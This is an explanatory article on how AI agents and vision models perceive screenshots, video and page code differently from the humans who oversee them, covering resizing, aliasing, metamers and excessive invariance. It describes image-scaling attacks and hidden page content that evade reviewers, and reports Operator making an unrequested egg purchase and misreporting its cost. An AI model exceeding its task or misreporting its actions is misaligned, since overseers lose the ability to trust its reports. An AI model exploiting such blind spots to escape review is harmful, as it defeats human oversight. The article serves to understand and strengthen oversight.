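# When AI systems perceive inputs differently from the humans overseeing them

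## How a person and a model can see the same input differently

Many AI systems decide what to do based on a screenshot, photograph, document or recording. An *overseer*, a person who approves, monitors or later reviews the system's actions, often checks a decision by opening the same material and judging whether the decision fits it. This check relies on the person and the model getting much the same information from the input. A *perception gap* is a systematic difference in the information they get. It can come from the software that prepares the input, the limits of eyes, ears and neural networks, or what the person and the model have each learned to ignore.

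In one small case from early 2025, the check worked. The columnist Geoffrey Fowler was paying $68 a month for internet access and asked Operator to find a cheaper plan. Operator was OpenAI's *computer-use agent*, an AI system that operates software by reading the screen, clicking and typing. The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025) recounts that Operator reported a plan for $13. Fowler thought the price was suspiciously low, looked in the agent's browser window and saw that the page offered "-$13", meaning $13 less than his current bill. The agent had missed the minus sign. When Fowler asked for the full price, it gave the right total and found a later $16 increase in the fine print, so it could read the page well enough after a follow-up question.

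Agents have improved since. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025, according to a note in *Introducing Operator* (2025). In a grocery test by the newsletter Understanding AI, Operator had read "Bananas (5)" as "Bananas 15", and ChatGPT agent transcribed 15 of the 16 items on the list.

Now suppose that Operator had gone ahead and switched Fowler's plan, and that a reviewer opened the saved screenshot a week later to judge whether this was reasonable. The reviewer would be assuming:

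- that the agent worked from an image of the screen, rather than from the code behind the page;
- that the image reached the network as sharp as it now looks on the reviewer's monitor;
- that everything the agent relied on is in the frame;
- that the reviewer will notice whatever in the picture matters;
- that the details the reviewer finds decisive are the ones that moved the model.

Any of these can fail without anybody tampering with anything.

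### Two paths from one file

A person looks at a file on a display and notices whatever their attention picks out. A model receives the file after preprocessing, which may resize, sample or crop it or split it into tokens (the short chunks of text that language models work on). The network turns the resulting numbers, called the *model input*, into a learned representation and then into an answer or a click. The person and the model can see the same file differently because preprocessing changes what the model receives, because they have different perceptual limits, and because they have learned to ignore or use different things.

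Preprocessing is the easiest of these to quantify. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to sending images to its Claude models, a 3840×2160 image is shrunk to 2576×1449 pixels for recent models (about 45% of the original pixels) and to 1456×819 for the others (about 14%). The model processes the image in blocks of 28×28 pixels. It receives only the first frame of an animation and no metadata. OpenAI lets developers choose the level of detail. By default, its GPT-6 Astra model receives a 3840×2160 image at its original dimensions, but the "low" setting shrinks it to fit within 512×512, leaving less than 2% of the pixels. A reviewer cannot tell from the saved file which setting was used.

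The sampling theorem limits how much fine detail a given number of pixels can carry, so small items on a screen are among the first to lose detail when a screenshot is shrunk. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 4K display, which is about 5 pixels wide after the screenshot is reduced to 1280×720. A minus sign is smaller than a checkbox, so it would be left with even fewer pixels.

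The model can also see more detail than the person. Anthropic's current developer documentation, *Computer use tool*, describes a zoom action that gives the model one region of the screen at full resolution. An agent that zoomed in on a price may have seen it more clearly than a reviewer looking at a shrunken full-screen capture.

An AI agent may read a web page without seeing a picture of it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that agents take in a page as text derived from its code, as a rendered image, or as both. The text usually comes from the DOM (the browser's structured record of everything on the page) or from the accessibility tree, a compact version that browsers keep for screen readers. *TimeWarp* (2026) prints one early Wikipedia home page in all these forms. The screenshot shows a page with a row of links across the top. The accessibility tree is a numbered list,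 with entries such as a link labelled "RecentChanges" and the tag "clickable", and no colours or sizes.

These versions differ in content as well as in form. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) points out that agents that read page code may receive material that is hidden, off-screen or visually played down for human visitors. The accessibility tree can also omit material. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that many production sites fall short of accessibility standards because nobody put in the extra work, and gives this as a reason why designers combine the tree with screenshots. Screenshots can miss things too. Anthropic's best-practice guidance mentions drop-down menus that the operating system draws outside the captured area, so a person at the screen sees the menu but the model does not.

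Human eyes discard a lot of detail, and they discard more the farther an object is from the centre of gaze. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) bases its experiments on the principle that later stages of vision cannot recover what an early stage discarded. The same is true of neural networks. If resizing an image erases a minus sign, a model cannot restore it by reasoning, though it may guess from context that one was there, as a person might. Both can look again, a person by moving their eyes and an agent by zooming in, if its developer has enabled the tool. A model may also fail to make good use of detail that survives preprocessing. OpenAI warns that its models may misread rotated text and may struggle with graphs whose lines differ only in being solid, dashed or dotted.

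Speech recognisers commonly use audio sampled 16,000 times a second, which can't capture frequencies above 8,000 hertz, while a young adult listening to the original recording can hear up to roughly 20,000 hertz. In text, the person often misses differences that the model receives. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look alike in most typefaces, but they have different character codes, so a language model receives different tokens for them.

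Even when a person and a model both have the same detail, they have learned to go through the input differently. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes people as navigating a page by contrast, colour, animation and grouping, whereas agents that read page code tend to process elements in the order they appear in the source. Such an agent may process a large red warning, which stands out to a person, as just another element in the sequence.

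A reviewer often cannot tell which of these causes was responsible. "Bananas 15" could come from brackets that blurred in resizing or from a poor guess about sharp ones, and the shopping list looks the same in either case.

### Invariance, sensitivity and metamers

An *invariance* is a change to the input that leaves an observer's response the same, and a *sensitivity* is a change that alters it. A good observer needs both, so that it ignores changes that are irrelevant to the task and responds to those that matter. The McGovern Institute's *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do* (2023) gives the example of recognising a word whoever speaks it, which requires invariance to the speaker's voice.

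*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) measures this difference in models that score how well a caption fits an image. The score of caption $c$ on image $I$ is $s(I,c)$. A paraphrase $c'$ means the same thing as $c$, so the score should barely change, and the invariance error is the average of $|s(I,c)-s(I,c')|$ over many paraphrases. A caption $c^{\dagger}$ with the wrong object, colour or number should score lower than $c$. The paper also measures how often $s(I,c) > s(I,c^{\dagger})$, which is about half the time for a model that cannot tell the two captions apart.

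*Metamers* are physically different stimuli that a given observer cannot tell apart. The original example, which Broderick and colleagues trace to Newton, is that a mixture of wavelengths can produce the same colour as a single wavelength. A computer screen shows yellow this way, by emitting red and green light and no pure yellow. This works because the eye has three types of cone cell, each of which adds up light over a broad band. *Mapping Quantitative Observer Metamerism of Displays* expresses this in matrix form. If $s$ lists a light's power at $N$ wavelengths and the $N \times 3$ matrix $L$ holds the sensitivities of the cones, the eye's response is the three numbers in $L^{\top}s$. Two lights match when $L^{\top}s_1 = L^{\top}s_2$. With a measurement every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, $s$ has 31 numbers and the response has 3, so the light can change in 28 independent ways without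 affecting the cones.

The matrix $L$ varies a little from person to person, so stimuli that match for one viewer can differ slightly for another. Metamers are therefore specific to an observer, and neural networks have them too. Researchers can synthesise *model metamers*, stimuli that produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image or sound does. Many of these look or sound like noise to people.

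An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model's answer changes but a person's normally does not. The *perturbation size*, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel, here on a scale of 0 to 255. With ε = 8, a pixel of brightness 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. ε measures change in pixel values, not in meaning. Erasing the minus sign from "-$13" changes only a few pixels, by up to the full 255, but turns a discount into a price.

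An opposite kind of adversarial example gets less attention. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) describes inputs whose correct label has changed while the model's prediction has not.

### What a reviewer can and cannot catch

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found that deep networks were both too sensitive to changes irrelevant to their task and too invariant to a wide range of relevant ones. A human observer and a model can each respond to a change or not, which gives four combinations.

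| | The model responds to the change | The model does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| **The person notices the change** | The reviewer can compare the action with what is visible, and the comparison is informative. | The model has passed over something plain to the reviewer. The reviewer can catch the error, or may wrongly credit the agent with having weighed it. |
| **The person does not notice** | The cause of the action is not visible to the reviewer. Adversarial examples belong here, and so does hidden page text. | Neither reacts. This is harmless if the change is trivial. If the change matters, the agent errs and the reviewer agrees. |

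Fowler noticed the minus sign, but the model didn't respond to it. Fowler caught it because $13 was an odd price, and might have missed it if the price had looked more ordinary. Asking a second model to check would help less than one might hope, because models tend to miss the same things. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) ranked images by how strongly each model's answers depended on the visual evidence in them. Across 15 pairs of models, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.40.

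Sometimes only the model responds to a change in the input. If the change should have made no difference, the reviewer sees either a strange action with no visible reason for it or a plausible action whose reason they never look for. But the model may be right to respond. For example, it may have read a cancellation fee in the page code that the screenshot leaves out, in which case a reviewer who overrules it makes a mistake.

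When a change to the input matters, the dangerous case is when neither the person nor the model responds to it. Unlike the other mismatches, this one leaves no disagreement for a careful person to notice, and the reviewer's agreement looks like confirmation. Fowler's second story comes close to this. Asked only to find cheap eggs, Operator bought a dozen for $31.43 and reported the total as $19.68. Fowler thinks this was probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees. A reviewer with a screenshot of that checkout could easily have arrived at the same wrong total. Fowler learned of the purchase from a credit card alert, which did not depend on anyone reading the screen correctly.

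### Approval, monitoring and later review

Human review takes three forms, and the gap affects each differently. In *live approval*, the agent stops and a person decides whether it may go on. In the system card for a later version of Operator, OpenAI says it aims to have the model ask before it submits a purchase or sends an email. Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio can similarly escalate to a person named in the settings. Approval works only when the agent asks, and Operator never asked about the eggs. If it had asked and quoted $19.68, Fowler would have been approving a wrong figure. Because Claude can return several actions in a single turn, Anthropic tells developers to put any human confirmation before each action rather than before each turn.

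*Monitoring* means watching while the agent works, with the power to step in. OpenAI's "Watch Mode" requires it on certain high-risk sites, such as email. The person watching sees the live page, including menus that a screenshot wouldn't capture, but has to keep up with the agent to notice a problem. If the agent is reading the page's code, the person and the agent are also seeing different versions of the page.

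*Later review* relies on a record. Microsoft advertises session replay for its computer-using agents as showing "exactly what the agent saw and did". Its documentation lists a screenshot for each step, click coordinates and timestamps, which is much more than many reviewers get. The detailed logs last seven days by default, and an administrator can choose to store them without screenshots. Even a complete log shows what the agent "saw" only to the extent that the stored screenshots match the model's input.

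*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes between logging an action and logging enough to reconstruct it. If a log notes that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned, nobody can reconstruct the action. Similarly, a log may include every click but omit the resized image, zoomed region or page text behind each one. If the agent reads page code, the log may record only a click on element 1582, and a reviewer cannot tell from a screenshot which element that was.

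On long tasks, the reviewer's attention is also a limit. *AgentHorizon* (2026) observes that the details that decide whether a task succeeded may be scattered across hundreds of screenshots and action logs. Sometimes the only screenshot in the record is one the agent never used. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) describes recordings that include the accessibility tree the agent had at each decision, but only one screenshot, taken after the agent's last action.

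## What theory predicts about sampling and invariance

The software that shrinks a screenshot for a model is subject to rules that engineers worked out for telephone and radio signals. The main one is the *sampling theorem*, which applies to anything measured at regular intervals, such as the brightness along a row of pixels, the air pressure in a recording or the position of an object in a film. If the signal contains only frequencies below half the sampling rate, the samples determine it completely. Detail too fine to meet this condition shows up in the samples as a coarser pattern that was not in the original. This is called *aliasing*.

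### A false pattern from fine stripes

Take a row of pixels with stripes at 0.45 cycles per pixel, so that one light stripe and one dark stripe together take up about 2.2 pixels. The brightness of pixel $n$ is

$$b_n = 128 + 100\cos(2\pi \cdot 0.45\,n).$$

Now suppose that software halves the width of the image by keeping every second pixel. The $m$-th pixel it keeps is $n = 2m$, so the stripes advance by 0.9 of a cycle from each kept pixel to the next. A cosine repeats after every full cycle and has the same values forwards and backwards, which gives

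$$\cos(2\pi \cdot 0.9\,m) = \cos(2\pi m - 2\pi \cdot 0.1\,m) = \cos(2\pi \cdot 0.1\,m).$$

The kept pixels therefore show a pattern at 0.1 cycles per sample. It repeats every 10 kept pixels, or every 20 pixels of the original.

| Pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original brightness | 228 | 33 | 209 | 69 | 159 | 128 | 97 | 187 | 47 | 223 | 28 |
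| Kept | 228 | | 209 | | 159 | | 97 | | 47 | | 28 |

The original brightness jumps up and down from pixel to pixel, but the kept values change smoothly from light to dark, then return to light over the next ten pixels. A person looking at the full-size image sees fine stripes, while the model receives bands nine times as wide. An image that actually contained such bands would have produced the same numbers, so the model cannot distinguish these false bands from real ones.

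*FVAR* (2025), a paper on generating images, gives the general rule for keeping every second sample:

$$\hat{D}(\omega) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[X(\omega) + X(\omega + \pi)\right].$$

Here $X$ is the frequency content of the original, $\hat{D}$ is that of the reduced version, and $\omega$ is frequency in radians per pixel, so that $\pi$ is half a cycle per pixel. Each frequency in the reduced image is a mixture of two from the original. For two-dimensional images, a formula in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) implies that keeping every $d$-th pixel in both directions mixes $d^2$ original frequencies into each reduced one, or 16 when $d = 4$.

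The standard remedy is to blur the image before discarding pixels. If only every second pixel will remain, the new limit is 0.25 cycles per pixel, and a perfect filter removes everything above it. That includes the stripes at 0.45, so the row becomes a uniform 128 and no false bands appear. Real filters come close to this. For example, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights of ½, ¼ and ¼, multiplies the strength of these stripes by $(1+\cos 162°)/2 \approx 0.024$. The false bands then vary by about 2 brightness levels either way, instead of 100.

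But the filter has also removed the stripes, so the model receives plain grey where the person still sees stripes. That doesn't matter if the stripes were decoration, but if they were the hatching that marks a restricted zone on a map, the model now receives no pattern instead of a false one.

Aliasing also makes the model's input depend on the exact position of things in the picture. If the striped picture moves one pixel to the left before the software shrinks it by keeping every second pixel, the false bands move nine original pixels to the right. A person comparing the two full-size pictures would barely see a difference.

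Similar effects can arise inside the network. Many networks shrink their internal maps of an image in stages, commonly by a factor of two each time, and *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) argues that most of them do this without meeting the condition in the sampling theorem. Researchers have redesigned some networks to filter the maps before shrinking them, which also changes the networks' metamers. Vision transformers, a common type of image network, cut the picture into square patches that don't overlap. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats this grid as a separate source of aliasing, because shifting the picture slightly changes which details share a patch.

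### How few pixels may count

Suppose software shrinks an image fourfold in each direction by keeping every fourth pixel in every fourth row, or one pixel in 16. For a 3840×2160 screenshot, it keeps 518,400 of about 8.3 million pixels, and the other 7.8 million could change in any way without affecting the result. A horizontal line one pixel thick, such as a small minus sign, survives only if it lies on a kept row, so it disappears three times out of four.

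Most resizing software uses more pixels than this, though sometimes not many more. Bilinear interpolation, a common default, computes each new pixel from only four source pixels, however large the reduction (Lohn, 2020, *Downscaling Attack and Defense*). Lohn's tests shrank images from 2000×2000 to 299×299, so at most 9% of the source pixels affected the result. Filtering lets many more pixels affect the result, but it lowered the accuracy of the two image classifiers Lohn tested by about 2 percentage points.

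These unused pixels make deliberate manipulation possible. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, trace such attacks to the many pixels that have little or no effect on the scaled image. In Lohn's experiment with a thousand manipulated images, people would see one picture at full size and the classifier received a different one. The classifier's accuracy on the picture people would see was 0.2%, compared with 87% on ordinary images. Filtering raised its accuracy on the manipulated images to 82%. A reviewer would have little reason to suspect the full-size file, but would see the second picture immediately on opening the resized version.

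### One frame in thirty

Video is also sampled in time. Google's developer documentation says that its Gemini models receive one frame per second by default. If the footage has 30 frames per second, the model gets one frame in 30. An event that lasts 0.3 seconds and could start at any moment has a 30% chance of appearing in a frame the model receives. Longer videos may be sampled even more sparsely. *The Escalator Problem* (2025) calculates that a model limited to 64 frames gets about one frame every five seconds from a five-minute video.

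The stripe arithmetic also applies to movement. If the steps of an escalator advance by 1.9 step lengths between sampled frames, the frames are the same as if the steps had moved backward by 0.1 of a step length, because the steps all look alike. A person watching the recording sees which way the escalator is moving, but the model's frames fit both directions.

In *Moment-Video*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a test of 1,000 questions about brief events in videos, such as an interface element that flashes after a command. They timed the relevant events for 300 of the questions and found that 87.7% lasted a second or less. They chose videos for their brief events, so this figure doesn't measure how common such events are in general. People answered 84.3% of a sample of the questions correctly. Sampling more frames helped Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro, which got 26.9% at one frame per second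 and 38.3% at five, but it did slightly worse at 8 and 16 than at five.

Most of the gap between people and models remained even when the sampled frames contained enough evidence to answer the question. Liu and colleagues had people check whether the frames sampled at 8 per second were enough to answer each of the 300 questions. For each openly available model in this check, the frames were sufficient for at least 278 questions, yet the models answered only 21% to 32% of those correctly. *LazySloth* (2026) found that extra frames can lower accuracy. On one set of short clips, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen 2.5 VL 7B, fell from 47.0% at one frame per second to 11.5% when it received every frame. The accuracy of another small model, Gemma 4 E4B, hardly changed.

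Which frames the model gets seems to matter more. *The Low Frequency Trap* (2026) tested Gemini on videos of a bouncing ball. Supplying frames from just before, during and just after each bounce raised the share of exactly correct answers from 19.5% to as much as 68.6%. This is an upper limit on what better frame selection could do, because somebody had already found every bounce for the model, and the number of frame groups matched the number of bounces.

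Google now offers an "agentic" mode for several Gemini models, in which the model moves around the video and changes the frame rate as it goes. The model can therefore return to a moment that its first pass missed, but two runs on the same file may use different frames. The response lists the steps at which the model loaded part of the video, so a reviewer can at least tell which mode was in use.

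### Why asking the model cannot recover lost detail

In a *feedforward network*, each stage uses only the output of the stage before it. Let $h_k(x)$ be the numbers that input $x$ produces at stage $k$, and let $f_{k+1}$ be the operation the next stage performs. Suppose two inputs, $x$ and $x'$, match at stage $k$.

1. If $h_k(x) = h_k(x')$, then $h_{k+1}(x) = f_{k+1}(h_k(x)) = f_{k+1}(h_k(x')) = h_{k+1}(x')$.
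2. The same step applies to every later stage, so the two outputs are equal.

Preprocessing counts as a stage here, and any reduction in size makes some different images identical. A 2×2 block of grey pixels has $256^4$, or about 4.3 billion, possible forms. If the software turns the block into a single pixel with 256 possible values, an average of nearly 17 million different blocks map to each value. Filtering changes which blocks merge, but it can't prevent merging.

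The proof assumes that no information bypasses the stage where the inputs match. A second copy of the image at higher resolution, a zoom tool, or the text of the page would break this assumption. Many models choose their words partly at random. For these models, the proof shows that each possible reply has the same probability under both inputs, although any two replies may differ.

Suppose resizing has erased the minus sign from "-$13", so the page produces the same model input as one showing "$13". A reviewer asks the model whether there was a minus sign. The model answers yes with the same probability $p$ for either page. It is right with probability $p$ about the page with the sign and $1-p$ about the page without it, which averages to exactly one half. Asking the model to think harder, or asking it ten times and taking the majority answer, may change $p$, but the average remains one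 half.

The model may still guess well from context. But the reviewer asked what the model saw and got an inference about what was probably there, which can sound identical to a report of what it saw. The wording of the question can also influence the answer. For example, the model can infer from "Didn't you see the minus sign?" that there was one.

Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Interface Aliases*, tested the argument on real vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They made pairs of images that differ visibly and have different correct answers, but become bit-for-bit identical when the model's own software resizes them. In one pair, one image has three marks and the other has two, and the question depends on how many there are. This is possible because resizing replaces pixels with weighted sums of their neighbours, and some arrangements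 of lighter and darker pixels cancel out in every sum.

All 45 image pairs that the researchers built for three models produced identical inputs, and none of the 147 control attempts did. For two of the models, the researchers could also read the scores behind each decision, and these were identical in all 18 pairs they compared. The proof made this result almost certain, but the experiment also shows that such collisions exist in preprocessing software that people use, including software that blends neighbouring pixels as it shrinks the image.

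It is much less informative about everyday errors. Cakiroglu and colleagues examined 20 resizing set-ups and could build pairs for 17, all of which shrink the image by a whole-number factor. Natural images rarely have dimensions that lead to such a factor. When the researchers resized 200 benchmark images to suitable dimensions, they obtained 48 pairs, and the added marks were clearly legible in only 8. They did not measure how often a model's ordinary mistakes come from lost detail.

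They did test what helps with ordinary images, using 1,280 items on which a model had to judge whether a step of reasoning about a picture was correct. Telling the model to look again at the relevant region raised the probability it gave to the right verdict by 0.2 percentage points, and further reasoning made no difference on average. Giving it a closer view of one region lowered that probability by 2.1 points. Choosing the best of ten closer views raised it by 3.5 points, so a new view can help when further reasoning doesn't, but choosing the best one required knowing the right answers.

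A wrong answer is weak evidence that the detail was lost, because the model may have had the detail and failed to use it.

### What networks learn to ignore

Resizing discards the same detail whatever the model is for. Training leads a network to discard more, and here the choice depends on the task. One common operation inside networks replaces every negative number with zero, so that −1 and −5 become indistinguishable from then on. Jacobsen and colleagues describe the effect with the *pre-image* of a layer, which is the set of all inputs that leave the layer in the same state as a given input $x$:

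$$\{x^* : F_i(x^*) = F_i(x)\},$$

where $F_i$ is the network up to layer $i$. Some of this merging is the whole purpose of a classifier, since every photograph of a goldfinch ought to lead to "goldfinch". It becomes excessive when the set includes images to which people would give different labels.

To see what was in these sets, they built a network that can run backwards. It keeps all the information in an image until the last step, which uses 1,000 scores, one for each type of object, and ignores the rest. The network turns a colour image of 224×224 pixels into about 150,000 numbers, so the last step ignores nearly all of them. They took the 1,000 scores from one image and the ignored numbers from another, and ran the network backwards to produce a new image. The new image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first.

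The model misclassified 29.5% of test images, against 30.4% for ResNet-18, a widely used network, so the defect wasn't due to an unusually weak model. Jacobsen and colleagues also found images with different content and nearly the same scores for ResNet-152, a larger network of the ordinary kind.

They blame the usual training objective. Let $y$ be the correct label, $z_s$ the scores that the network uses and $z_n$ the numbers that it ignores. Because this network loses nothing before the last step, the information that the image $x$ carries about the label splits into two parts:

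$$I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n \mid z_s).$$

Training increases the first part, the information in the scores. Once the scores predict the training labels perfectly, the ignored numbers add no information about the labels of the training images, even if they contain several other good cues to the same label. Training then does not push the network to learn those cues until the one it relies on fails.

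Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated this failure with handwritten digits. They added a single bright pixel to each training image, in a position that gave away the digit. A ResNet learned to label the training images without error, but it mislabeled 73.8% of the test images when they removed the pixel. When the giveaway was instead a background texture, randomly reassigned at test time, the ResNet mislabeled 87.8%. In the network that can run backwards, a different training objective reduced the errors, but only to 34.7% and 60.0%.

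A reviewer of the training images would have looked at each 7 and agreed with the model's answer of "7". Nothing in the answers would have revealed that the model was relying on a pixel, rather than on the shape the reviewer was looking at, before that pixel disappeared.

### The price of ignoring small changes

*Adversarial training* adds adversarial examples to the training data, labelled with the answer a person would give, to teach the model to keep its answer the same under any small change. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that this can worsen the opposite problem, where a model keeps its answer after a small change that would lead a person to change theirs.

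Suppose the correct label of $x$ is A, and some change $\Delta$ of size at most ε turns it into an input whose correct label is B. A model $f$ whose output stays the same under all changes of size up to ε must give $f(x) = f(x+\Delta)$. That answer can't be both A and B, so the model is wrong about at least one of the two inputs.

Choosing a small ε does not fully solve this problem. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that alters the correct label of $x$. A model trained to ignore changes only up to this size may still react to larger changes that make no difference to a person, such as a uniform brightening of the whole picture. If it is trained to ignore all changes up to a larger size, it will also ignore some that matter. A single limit could avoid both errors if there were a measure of size under which every harmless change was smaller than every harmful one. Tramèr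 and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the original classification task perfectly.

Jacobsen's 2019 paper illustrates the problem with an extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. No change to the input can alter its answer, so it is perfectly robust but useless. A more realistic example is a digit classifier that first turns pixels darker than half brightness black and the rest white. This step protects it well against small changes in brightness, because most of them don't push a pixel across the threshold. But it can also make a 1 and a 4 identical if some strokes are faint. By the argument about lost information, no later stage of the classifier can then tell the two digits apart.

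#### The experiment with human labellers

Tramèr and colleagues tested the trade-off on MNIST, a collection of 28×28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They altered images by limited amounts to try to change which digit each one showed, then asked 40 people to label 100 images each, half of them unmodified. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a new label.

An automated method succeeded on 21 of 100 images when it could change each pixel by up to about 77 on the 0 to 255 scale, and on 37 when the limit was 102. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand, and succeeded 88% of the time with the limit at 102. A separate automated method, which changed about 25 of the 784 pixels by any amount, succeeded on 55 of 100. Everyone agreed on 98 out of 100 unmodified digits.

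They then compared the models with the new human labels, using only images whose most common human label had changed. The table shows how often three of the models agreed with people.

| Images | No robustness training | Binary-ABS | Adversarially trained for ε ≈ 77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified digits | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| A few pixels changed | 80% | 47% | 56% |
| Every pixel within 77 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
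| Every pixel within 102 | 51% | 8% | 16% |

Binary-ABS is a robust design that works with black-and-white versions of the pixels. The ordinary model often missed the change, and the robust models missed it more often in every row of modified digits, though some of these percentages are based on few images. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of models to withstand increasingly large changes, the models' agreement with people on these images fell. Even models trained for changes of less than about 25 did worse than an ordinary one.

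One model came with a proof from its developers that, for at least 87% of the test digits, it would still give the original correct answer after any change of up to 102 per pixel. On the 100 images altered automatically, its answer matched the original label 96% of the time and the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed only that the model's answer would stay the same, and some of the changes it covered had turned the digit into a different one.

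Ordinary testing did not reveal any of this, since all the models in the table scored 99% on unmodified digits. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the dataset is too tidy. Its digits are centred and straightened, and few or none are ambiguous cases halfway between two digits, so crude properties can work as cues. For example, the number of bright pixels is fairly good evidence for an 8 in MNIST, though presumably a much weaker clue in handwriting generally. Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data reduced the excessive invariance, but models trained to withstand large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

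#### From digits to screens

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because, in 2020, it was the only image task on which anyone had trained models to withstand large changes. They expect the trade-off to affect photographs too, particularly those with small but important objects, because covering a small object takes only a small total change. A minus sign in a screenshot is one such object. But changes limited to ε = 8, as in the earlier example, couldn't erase dark text from a white page, because each pixel would have to change by far more. How much the trade-off matters for an agent reading a screen therefore depends on which changes it learned to ignore in training, and developers rarely publish that.

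The mathematics proves that certain inputs exist, or that a model must be wrong about one of a pair, but it doesn't estimate how often an agent will meet such inputs in ordinary work. Tramèr et al. and Jacobsen et al. searched for their images or built them, so their percentages are not error rates for everyday use.

The labelling experiment also does not show whether a reviewer would notice. The 40 people looked at one digit at a time and had to name it themselves. A person approving an agent's action starts with the agent's answer, has a whole screen to check, and may never look closely at the part that matters.

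## Metamer experiments with people and with neural networks

Metamers differ only in information that an observer discards, so they are a good way to find out what the observer ignores. Researchers have built metamers for human vision and for neural networks, and have tested whether people and networks ignore the same things.

### What people miss away from the centre of gaze

According to one common theory, the visual system keeps only averages of what lies away from the centre of gaze, taken over patches called *pooling windows* that get larger farther from the centre. If the theory is right, someone could rearrange a picture inside each window without changing the averages, and the result would look the same as the original to a viewer whose eyes stayed still.

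A window at an angle $e$ from the centre of gaze has the diameter

$$d = s \cdot e,$$

where $s$ is the *scaling*. With $s = 0.5$, a window 10 degrees from the centre of gaze is 5 degrees across. On a monitor 60 cm away, that is a patch about 5 cm wide, roughly 10 cm from where the person is looking. Larger windows leave more room for rearrangement, so experimenters look for the *critical scaling*, the largest value at which people still can't tell the pictures apart.

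The answer depends on which quantity the windows average. The simplest is luminance, or brightness. Spectral energy measures how strong the edges and stripes of each size and orientation are, but not exactly where they lie. Texture statistics also capture which of these features tend to occur together.

In 2011, Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli reported a critical scaling of about 0.5 for texture statistics. This value attracted attention because it matched the rate at which the regions that V2 neurons respond to grow with distance from the centre of gaze. V2 is an early area of the visual cortex. The value also roughly matched the spacing at which neighbouring objects become hard to identify in peripheral vision. Many researchers took it to mean that people see the periphery of a scene as little more than texture.

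Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, pointed out that observers in earlier experiments had compared synthetic pictures only with each other, never with the original photographs. This left a gap in the evidence, because two samples of random noise are also hard to tell apart, but either is easy to tell from a photograph.

Wallis and colleagues therefore included the original photographs. They showed people three pictures in a row, two of them identical, and asked which was the odd one out. At a scaling of 0.5, every participant distinguished photographs from synthetic versions much more often than the one-third of the time expected from guessing. The critical scaling was 0.36 for pictures dominated by textures such as grass, gravel or fur, and 0.22 for pictures with more structure, such as faces, text and buildings.

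If the visual system uses the same windows for every picture, the picture that is hardest to imitate limits how large those windows can be. For two of the photographs, the estimated limit was about 0.14. The true limit may be lower, because people easily spotted the synthetic versions of both at 0.25, the smallest scaling the researchers could produce.

Broderick and colleagues measured the two simpler quantities with eight observers and a display 54 degrees wide. A picture appeared for a fifth of a second, then reappeared half a second later with its left or right half changed. The observer said which half had changed. The table combines their results with the earlier ones.

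| What the windows average | Pictures compared | Critical scaling | Window width 10° from gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminance | Photograph and synthetic | 0.017 | 0.2° |
| Spectral energy | Photograph and synthetic | 0.065 | 0.7° |
| Spectral energy | Two synthetic | 0.252 | 2.5° |
| Texture statistics, structured scenes | Photograph and synthetic | 0.22 | 2.2° |
| Texture statistics, textured scenes | Photograph and synthetic | 0.36 | 3.6° |
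| Texture statistics, Freeman and Simoncelli | Two synthetic | about 0.5 | 5° |

Broderick and colleagues attribute the effect of the comparison to how the pictures are made. Synthesis usually starts from random noise, and whatever the averages don't constrain stays noisy. Two synthetic pictures can therefore look alike to a person even though both look different from the photograph. When one observer compared energy-matched pictures whose synthesis had started from different photographs instead of noise, the critical scaling fell to 0.114. The values from comparisons with photographs are the better guide to what people cannot see, and they are much smaller than the original claim suggested.

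At the critical scaling for luminance, the model keeps about a fifth as many numbers as the picture has pixels. The synthetic pictures differed greatly from the originals pixel by pixel, but observers looking at the centre could not tell the difference. Anyone who looks straight at the outer parts of the pictures can see the distortions clearly.

An overseer looking at one part of a screen therefore has blind areas too. Suppose a reviewer is reading the label on a "Confirm" button while the order total is 20 degrees away. Screens are full of text and sharp edges, the kind of content in which Wallis and colleagues found people most sensitive to distortion. But noticing that two pictures differ is much easier than reading a price in peripheral vision, and a reviewer usually has no second picture to compare. Looking at the total removes this blind area, but the reviewer needs a reason to look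 there.

#### After looking around

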